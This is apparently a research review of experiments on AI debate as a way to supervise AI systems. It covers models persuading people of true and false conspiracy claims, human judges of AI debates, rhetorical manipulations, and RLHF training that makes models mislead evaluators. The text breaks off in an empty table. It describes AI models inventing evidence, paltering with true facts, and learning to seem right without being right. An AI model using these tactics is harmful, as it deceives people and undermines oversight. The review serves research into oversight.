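This kind of caution protects existing beliefs, whether or not they are true. Mercier himself thinks people more often go wrong by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, found this among tournament chess players. The players assessed positions from past games and could revise their assessments after seeing another player's. Weaker players lost more by sticking to their first assessment when a stronger player's was available. They saw only the other player's assessment, with no argument for it.

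In a debate, such stubbornness helps the liar whenever the truth is surprising. An honest debater then needs an argument strong enough to overcome it, so it again matters how often such an argument exists.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

Laughlin and his colleague Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrating an answer to a group. The members must agree on a system for solving the problem, such as arithmetic, and they need enough information to solve it within that system. Those who can't find the solution must know enough to recognise it when they see it. The member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

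The Linda problem meets all four. A forecast of a new policy's effects may fail the first two, because people can disagree about how to settle the question and much of the evidence does not exist yet. Hard technical questions often fail the last two. The experts at OpenAI knew that a physics argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, so they could not demonstrate it. Even when a demonstration exists, a judge may not be able to follow it.

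Group experiments also don't include liars. A group member with the wrong answer usually believes it and is willing to learn, whereas a dishonest debater gains nothing by admitting a mistake. The experiments with paid advocates did include liars, and their problems varied in difficulty. In their second analysis, Boudreau and McCubbins called a problem hard if fewer than half of the students working alone had solved it. The table shows estimated earnings per problem, with 50 cents for a perfect score.

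| Version | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No advocates | 29 cents | 2 cents |
| Advocates only name an answer | 25 cents | 13 cents |
| Advocates exchange reasons | 45 cents | 12 cents |
| Advocates only name an answer, with a $1 fine for lying | 44 cents | 36 cents |

If listeners answered every problem, 45 cents corresponds to 95% correct answers and 12 cents to 62%. On easy problems, the arguments led listeners to the correct answer nearly every time, even though one of the two advocates was always lying. On hard problems, listeners who read the arguments did no better than those who heard only the two answers. The small fine for lying helped far more than the arguments did on these problems, but only someone who already knows the answer can impose it.

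Boudreau and McCubbins suggest two explanations for the failure on hard problems. The reasons may have been too difficult for most listeners to follow, or the advocates may have stopped giving reasons and just accused each other of lying. Better advocates might have helped listeners more in three short turns, and listeners might have done better with more than 60 seconds. But the truth advantage was largest on problems that most students could already solve alone, while debate is meant for questions that the judge can't solve alone. Procedures that narrow a dispute to one checkable step are meant to avoid this problem by leaving the judge an easy question to decide, even when the original question is hard.

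## AI persuaders arguing for truth and for falsehood

When one person argues for a true claim and another for a false one, differences between the speakers can hide a truth advantage or be mistaken for one. The paid liars in the maths experiments, for example, were students with no practice at deceiving anyone. Researchers can instead have the same language model argue for both conclusions, which keeps fluency and general knowledge constant, although the model's training may still make it argue one side better or more readily.

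This research grew out of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study in which AI argued only for the truth. The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to explain why. Some then discussed the theory for about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and tried to answer them. Others discussed an unrelated topic with it. On a 100-point scale, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and by 12.3 points more when the researchers repeated the experiment. The drop in the first experiment had not faded two months later, which makes it far more durable than the effects of most fact-checks. However, only 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought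 it more likely false than true.

The exact figures may change. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and published a dataset with stray rows. They told the journal *Science* that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size, which the journal was checking when it issued the notice. The main finding probably stands, since the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced it in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

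### One model on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then had models argue both for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. If the models had instead argued against a theory with believers and for it with sceptics, the researchers could not have told whether a difference in results came from the arguments or from the many other differences between the two groups.

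Half of the participants, chosen at random, talked to a model that promoted their theory, and the other half talked to one that debunked it. In three of the experiments, both models were told to build the most compelling case possible, argue as a confident expert, and invent evidence if it helped. Their instructions differed only in which side to argue. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so the promoting model was nearly always arguing for a false theory.

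The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Participants started with an average confidence of 55. Promotion raised it by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The difference between the sizes of these effects was small enough to be due to chance. The table also includes the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, and three of the four newer models from the last experiment.

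| Model | Change after promotion | Change after debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The three newer models moved people an average of about 20 points in each direction, further than GPT-4o did. They also wrote about twice as many words per conversation, and the participants were about ten years younger than in the first two experiments, so better arguments may not fully explain the larger shifts. The fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

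The average shifts were equal, but they were distributed differently. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the debunking model moved at least 40 points its way, compared with 7% of those who heard the promoting model. The promoting model more often produced small shifts. A small shift is enough to change the verdict of a judge who starts near 50, so larger shifts don't win the truthful side any more verdicts. They could matter for a judge who starts out 90% confident in a false answer, who would need to move at least 40 points. But the experiments excluded people that confident, and very large shifts may be less common among them.

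Participants rated the model promoting a false theory more favourably than the model debunking it. In the first experiment they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), found it less adversarial, and thought it gave them more new information. They considered both models about equally unbiased. The debunking model probably did worse because participants had each picked a theory they found half plausible, so it had to contradict them. However, the same paper's pooled comparison of all four experiments favours the debunking model by 0.23 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with these ratings or with the paper's own abstract. Even if the two models were rated equally, a debate judge would gain nothing by rewarding whichever side seems more informative.

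Arguing for the truth had a larger advantage when the measure was what people would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion by Claude or Grok changed private belief substantially, but it raised the share who would post in favour by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that might be false. A judge who has to sign and defend a verdict might be more cautious too, although a judge, unlike a social media user, can't choose to say nothing.

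### Misleading with true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers stopped allowing the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the rule. The researchers call this result exploratory because they did not register an analysis plan in advance for this experiment, as they did for the other three.

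The drop had two causes. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began by presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of its former effect.

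Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but their figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much. If the model had always complied and raised belief by 7.6 points, the effect of promotion would have fallen by 4.3 points, from 11.9 to 7.6. The noncompliant conversations account for the remaining drop of about 3 points. This split is approximate, because the model may have complied less often when the theory was hardest to defend.

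This matters for debate because a system trained to win would not change sides halfway through. The fairer comparison is between conversations in which the model was willing to argue the false side and similar conversations in which it debunked. Debunking was still ahead in that comparison, but only by 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.06 to 6.12).

The false side's remaining influence came mostly from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, someone suggesting that the moon landings were faked can truthfully say that the flag seems to ripple in the photographs, that the sky behind it has no stars, and that NASA erased its original tapes of the first moonwalk. They leave out that a rod held the flag up, that the exposures were too short to capture stars, and that recordings of the broadcast survive.

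Even models that were free to lie relied heavily on true statements. About three quarters of GPT-4o's claims in favour of the theories were not false by the fact-checking model's standard. The most accurate quarter of its conversations promoting the theories raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, not far below the averages for all such conversations. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more suggestive facts behind them. Still, among the newer models, Claude made false claims at about half the rate of Gemini or Grok and raised belief in the theories the most.

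A critic who supplies the missing fact still has to persuade the judge that it matters. The judge also cannot treat the omission as proof of dishonesty, because honest speakers leave things out too.

### A correction from someone the judge trusts

The researchers could not ethically leave people believing what a model had made up. After the misleading conversation, participants read that the AI might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

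A correction that more than reverses a false belief is impressive, since most corrections in the psychological literature remove only part of one. But people who had first heard the case for the theory still ended 6 to 10 points more favourable to it than people who had heard only the debunking model. The debunking-only group ended 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. Some of that gap may be continued influence, and some may arise because the corrector was rebutting particular false claims rather than making the whole case against the theory.

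The correction also had advantages that a critic in a debate would lack. The researchers told participants that the first speaker might have deceived them, and nobody rebutted the correction. A debate judge may know that one side is lying, but each side will accuse the other. The model also had no opponent during the original persuasion.

In the last experiment, the corrector also talked to people who had heard the debunking model. It undid the effect of promotion but preserved the effect of debunking, so participants did not simply drift back towards their first opinion whenever a second speaker criticised the first. This is encouraging for debate, since the corrector weakened only the false case. But the corrector was honest both times, and the experiments did not include a dishonest one attacking a true case, which is what a truthful debater would face.

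General distrust of AI is a poor substitute for an honest checker. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Choosing judges who distrust AI would therefore make them harder to persuade of true claims as well as false ones. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the chatbot's statements can make users more sceptical without necessarily making them better at telling true statements from false ones.

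### Questions with a known answer

Conspiracy theories are an odd test case because people have often heard arguments about them before, and each participant had chosen one they found tempting. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead. Participants answered ten two-option questions of three kinds (trivia, illusions and forecasts) and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with a partner, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Partners were randomly assigned on each question to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

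| Partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy from that baseline by 12.2 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. Deception looks stronger in percentage points, but truth looks stronger relative to the room for change, since accuracy could rise by only about 30 points but fall by 70. Truthful persuasion eliminated 41% of the wrong answers, while deceptive persuasion eliminated 22% of the right ones.

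Odds are a better measure because they don't depend on the starting point in this way. People working alone were right about 2.4 times for every time they were wrong. Claude's truthful arguments raised that to 4.7 and its deceptive ones lowered it to 1.2, roughly doubling and halving the odds of a right answer. Human persuaders had smaller effects, but these were also similar in size, multiplying the odds by 1.5 when truthful and dividing them by 1.4 when deceptive. In a follow-up experiment with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, deception had the larger effect. Truthful arguments multiplied the odds by 1.7, and deceptive ones divided them by 2.2.

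If a judge heard Claude argue for both the truth and the falsehood, and each argument kept its full effect, the two effects would cancel out. The judge would be right about 70% of the time, the same as with no arguments. Debate can improve on that only if hearing one side changes how persuasive the other is.

Quiz takers became harder to deceive as they went on. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, the rate at which they chose it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear decline when Claude argued for the right one. If someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Nothing similar happened with human partners. A judge who hears many debates might learn in the same way, but if the two debaters are copies of one model, distrust of that model gives the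 judge no reason to prefer either of them.

Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used more words of absolute certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than people did, and that persuaders who used more of them were more successful. The researchers did not vary this wording experimentally, so it may not be what made Claude persuasive. If sounding certain does persuade people, either side can do it, and an honest debater who admits to doubt would be at a disadvantage.

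*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a newer set of experiments, did find that true claims were more persuasive than false ones, but only in conversation. When people saw only a hint naming an answer, they were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as the other way. This fits the results with student advocates on easy maths problems, where exchanging reasons helped listeners more than a bare answer did. One proposed explanation is that someone defending a falsehood is more likely to contradict themselves or reason badly, and that listeners can notice.

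There is some direct evidence that people notice bad reasoning. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) studied how people judged news headlines that an AI had labelled true or false with a reason attached. It separates logically valid reasons, whose truth would guarantee that the label was right, from invalid ones. If the AI wrongly labels a headline about a mayor's arrest as true, "Police arrested the mayor on Monday" would be a valid reason, though a false one, while "the city has a high crime rate" would be invalid even if true. People believed false headlines less when the AI's reason was invalid than when it was valid. Overall, however, deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. Listeners can notice that a reason doesn't support its conclusion even when they can't tell whether the reason is true, so a skilled liar will argue validly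 from false facts.

In the last of the 2026 experiments, the truth advantage in conversation was statistically significant for human persuaders but not for language models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that this is because people find deliberate deception difficult, since persuaders did worst when they argued for claims they knew to be false. If so, the truth advantage in experiments with human advocates comes partly from a shortage of good liars, as Irving and Askell feared. The paper also says the advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive.

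### Whether accuracy costs a persuader anything

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that the methods that made language models more persuasive on political issues also systematically made them less accurate. They tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and changing the instructions raised it by up to 27%, mostly by getting models to use more information.

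This may be evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones, or it may equally be a side effect, because a model that has to produce more facts may run out of ones it is sure of. The conspiracy experiments help separate these explanations. The rule against false claims did not detectably reduce GPT-4o's persuasiveness when it was debunking. The version without safeguards made more false claims while debunking than the standard version (11.8% against 4.5%) but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to add little to a case that already has good evidence, and more to a case that lacks it.

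Which of the two readings of these experiments is right therefore depends on what stops a persuader from inventing evidence. When nothing did, arguments for truth and for falsehood were about equally persuasive with GPT-4o, with the three newer models that complied (on average), and on the quiz questions answered with Claude's help. When a model followed a rule against inventing evidence, arguments for the truth were more persuasive. GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build something like this rule into a model, at least for well-known conspiracy theories on which the model has plenty of reliable information. Developers could not easily check whether a model was following the rule on a question that no human expert can answer.

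In a debate, the critic has to enforce the rule by exposing invented facts as they appear. If critics did this perfectly, liars could mislead only with true statements. The truthful side would then win roughly 55% of the time, far below the 90% the OpenAI team wanted. This estimate assumes that debunking has the same 3.1-point lead it had when the model was willing to argue both sides, that judges start at 50, that the two effects add up, and that judges' final opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points. It leaves out what the critic gains by supplying the facts the liar omitted, and what the liar gains by answering.

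## AI debates judged by people

The most direct way to measure how often a truthful debater wins is to stage debates over questions with known answers and count the verdicts. Researchers returned to this method in 2022, after the physics debates at OpenAI. Judges' accuracy has since ranged from about 50% to 88%, and much of the difference seems to depend on what the judge could check.

### Short debates over a story the judge can open

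Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue about stories of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For each question, the researchers collected one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three short quotations from the story. For each judge who chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

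The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and seemed the most plausible alternative to careful ones. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with only the story, 73.3% when they also had both sides' quotations, and 71.7% when they had the arguments as well, so the quotations apparently helped but the arguments about them did not. Judges slightly favoured longer arguments, and nearly a quarter of those who answered a later survey had distrusted and ignored the arguments.

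In the earlier experiment, the writers worked independently and did not rebut each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes per verdict, and kept only the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. Wrong verdicts rose from 17.5% to 20.7%, and judges abstained on the rest. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that debate helped. Reviewers rated the arguments for right answers higher than those for wrong ones, so weak honest arguments do not explain the result. The judges could open the story themselves, which left the debaters less to add.

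### Evidence that only the debaters can read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), only the debaters could read the story, so the judge depended on what they argued and quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time when people debated, and 74% of the time in consultancy, where a single person argued for an assigned answer that might be wrong (p = 0.04 for the difference). People who read the stories without a time limit get about 89% of the hard questions right. The better half of the judges all reached at least 90% in human debates, but choosing the best judges by their scores overstates how good they are.

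Debate had no such advantage when a language model did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debaters and 80% with an AI consultant. They gave the AI debaters only 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. According to Michael and colleagues, judges did well with the AI consultant partly because it was much worse than people at defending a wrong answer.

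*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hidden-story design with better AI debaters. Non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Verdicts also improved when the debaters were made more persuasive, though one would expect them to get worse if persuasion mainly helped the liar.

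Hiding the story from the judge favours the truthful side when a program confirms that each quotation appears in it. Debaters can then withhold evidence but cannot forge it, which is the condition under which the economic models predict that the facts will come out. In one example from 2022, the question was what an alien ship that had trapped some people mainly cared about. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters make such demands. The opponent replied with another line from the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

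The opponent also said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opponent couldn't prove this by quoting the story, but the other side could have disproved it with a single quotation, so their failure to produce one counts as evidence for the claim.

This design only partly models the supervision of a more capable AI system. Carro and colleagues cite an objection by Kenton and others that such a system would surpass people in reasoning and many other skills, while these debaters' only advantage is access to a text that the judge can't see. A short story also leaves little room for an obfuscated argument with a thousand steps, and for many important questions, no text contains the answer.

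### Judges with strong prior beliefs

Irving and Askell worried that debate would amplify a judge's biases. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether surgical masks block aerosols better than homemade cloth ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

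| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, but their own test of whether its benefit depended on a judge's views was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

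Among mainstream judges, about 15% of verdicts changed from wrong to right after debate, the same share as after consultancy. But adding an opponent reduced the share that changed from right to wrong, from 22.9% after consultancy to 8.6% after debate.

In the consultancy sessions, a single consultant argued with no opponent. When the consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, truthful consultants overturned 75% of wrong answers, while lying ones still overturned 51% of right answers. This is some evidence that truth has an advantage, but people who start out right may have better reasons for their answer and so be harder to persuade.

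Confidence made errors harder to correct. Judges who were at most 40% confident in a wrong answer abandoned it after 62% of debates, but those who were at least 70% confident did so after only a third. Judges also remained overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

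The experiment has a weakness as a test of bias. Irving and Askell worried about judges whose beliefs lead them to the wrong answer, but the sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. Their general views therefore can't have caused many extra errors on these particular claims.

### Debates without a text to quote

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose claims on which a judge's general belief mattered much more. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten scientific and technological developments. For example, participants first said whether they thought supersonic aircraft existed, then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. Either the government banned supersonic passenger flights, or it paid for research into them and gave up. Each participant then read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.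 Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, and neither had hidden text or verified quotations.

Of the 92 people in the main debate experiment, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards, a statistically significant improvement (p = .028). But the 95% confidence interval around the final figure runs from about 47% to 67%. Because that range includes the 50% expected from guessing, the experiment doesn't show that judges ended up more accurate than chance.

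Starting below 50% made improvement easier. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have risen from 41.3% to 50% on average, which is more than half of the actual gain. However, they would have lost half of their right answers on average, while the real judges lost only 4 of 38 (11%) and corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers (35%). If judges who started at 50% had changed their minds at the same rates, they would have reached about 62%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16, which suggests that the low starting point contributed about 4 points.

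In two other experiments from the same project, people read the same kind of debate and judged it alone before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105, but neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three experiments, the 324 judges' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a confidence interval of about 53% to 64%, which excludes chance. Little of that rise came from a low starting accuracy.

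Judges' prior beliefs still mattered a great deal. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges who held the right general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who held the wrong one. The second group improved more but still chose the false side most of the time.

Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 judges, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Judges were 8.9 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24, so the direct comparison is less clear than these changes suggest.

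Carro and colleagues also had 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judge a different claim on the same topic. 58.4% of them judged it correctly. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the result could also be due to chance, and the comparison with the main experiment is consistent with a difference of 13 to 15 percentage points in either direction.

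Some of the errors may be in the answer key. The researchers wrote the statements, and no domain expert checked them. One statement marked as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Voting and discussion

The highest accuracy in the project came from combining verdicts. After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the debate readers into 72 groups of three who had read about the same claim but never met. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The confidence interval around 65.3% is about 54% to 75%, which excludes chance.

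The arithmetic of majority voting accounts for most of the groups' advantage over individual judges. If three independent judges are each right 58.6% of the time, their majority will be right 63% of the time, which almost exactly matches the simple vote's accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

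Juries in which most members held the wrong general belief still did badly under weighted voting. Their accuracy rose from 19.4% to only 44.4%, compared with a rise from 72.2% to 86.1% for juries in which most members held the right one.

Talking to each other did not help the judges. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another version, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

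Judges' confidence was more informative. In a combined sample of debate judges, verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. Developers could train only on these verdicts, but they would have to discard nearly three quarters of the data. They would also need to know that more confident verdicts are more accurate on the questions at hand, and in the next experiment they were not.

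### Rhetorical tricks and speaking order

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment with 369 people who each read and judged one AI debate about a detective story. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. One debater correctly accuses Fiona Duncan, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. The researchers told the debaters to keep to the facts of the story, which the judges never saw. The wrong suspect was the innocent character whom earlier readers of the story had suspected most.

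In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had a language model rewrite one side's arguments using one of four manipulations. The rewritten arguments kept returning to a fact from the opening (anchoring), relied on a logical fallacy, described ordinary evidence in professional jargon, or were longer. The researchers applied each manipulation equally often to the true side and the false side.

On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even contest, the truthful side would win about 59% of debates if only it used a manipulation, and about 41% if only the lying side did. The estimates for single manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant because only about 75 people saw each kind.

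The researchers had also screened the debates, using six AI models as judges. They kept a manipulated version only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore overstate the effect of a trick chosen at random. They may be a better estimate of the effect of a debater trained to win, because training also selects for tricks that work.

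Some of the shift was rational, because the longer arguments included an additional relevant reason, with supporting facts, and a careful judge ought to have given them some extra weight. It is also puzzling that the tricks seem to have helped only the second speaker. In unmanipulated debates, 71% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect, compared with 67% when the first speaker used a trick and 50% when the second speaker did. Only 72 people read unmanipulated debates, so this could be noise.

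Debate gave judges little help with these stories, even without manipulation. Judges identified the culprit in 37 of 72 unmanipulated debates, and accuracy across the whole experiment was also just over half. The most confident judges were right less than half of the time. The 88 people who correctly said which side had used a trick chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Distrusting the side that uses a trick helps only if that side is lying, and in this experiment it was telling the truth half of the time.

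Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of that gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help only when the decisive clue is physical.

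Speaking order seemed to matter more than any trick. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. The researchers had the truthful side speak first in two stories and second in the other two, but never reversed the order within a story. The result therefore compares one pair of stories with another, although the researchers treat it as a clean comparison of speaking order because the split was even.

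Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second. The last two differ by 22 points despite having the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may also explain the pattern. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of the story from the effect of order. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and presenting every debate in both orders, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

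### Comparing the designs

The table compares the conditions in which judges heard from two sides. For the 2022 experiments, it uses the version with counter-arguments.

| Experiment | Who had the source text | Verified quotations | Debaters | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Debaters, and the judge for a few minutes | Yes | Paid writers | 72% | 75% with the story and quotations |
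| Michael and colleagues | Debaters | Yes | People | 84% | 74% after consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | Debaters | Yes | AI | 78% | 80% after consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Debaters | Yes | AI | Up to 88% | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debaters | No, but they cited sources | AI | 70% | 63% before debate, 60% after consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Nobody | No | AI | 58% | 41% before debate, 49% after consultancy |
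| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | Debaters | No | AI | 51% | – |

Judges did best when the debaters could quote verifiably from a text that the judge didn't have. More capable debaters did not make up for the absence of such a text. Claude Opus 4.5 is far stronger than any model available in 2023, yet the judges of its debates were much less accurate than those who read debates between people. The experiments also differ in their questions and in how much practice the judges had, so the text may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

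Verified quotations would probably have helped judges little with the detective stories. The debaters were already keeping to the facts, and the judge had to decide whether the heel marks mattered more than the large pockets. Quotations settle a question about a story when a passage bears directly on the answer, but they help less when both sides have true facts and disagree about what those facts mean.

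The choice of baseline affects how good debate looks. Consultancy is easy to beat because about half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer. If every consultant convinced the judge, judges would be right only about half the time. As AI systems become better liars, debate's lead over consultancy could therefore grow without debate becoming more accurate. Judges' own verdicts before the debate are a harder baseline to beat. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's advantage was 10 points over consultancy but 7 points over those initial verdicts.

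Parrish and colleagues compared debate with the most demanding baseline, in which judges saw the same quotations without the arguments, and debate did no better. Their judges could also look at the story, so the result may not hold when the text is hidden. To test that, a study could hide the story and show some judges the whole debate and others only the verified quotations that each side picked. If the second group did nearly as well as the first, the arguments would have contributed very little.

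## Training persuaders and critics to win

In most of the AI debates that people have judged, researchers told the debaters which side to argue but didn't train them to win. Oversight by debate would also train a system by rewarding it each time it won, across a very large number of debates. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, makes whatever earned a reward more common, including unsound arguments that persuade the judge.

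### More convincing without being more correct

Developers have long used human approval as a training reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is rewarded for answers the second scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

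The researchers trained small language models to answer two-option questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward based on the general preferences of chatbot users and another based on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

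| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts before and after training | Rise in approval of wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
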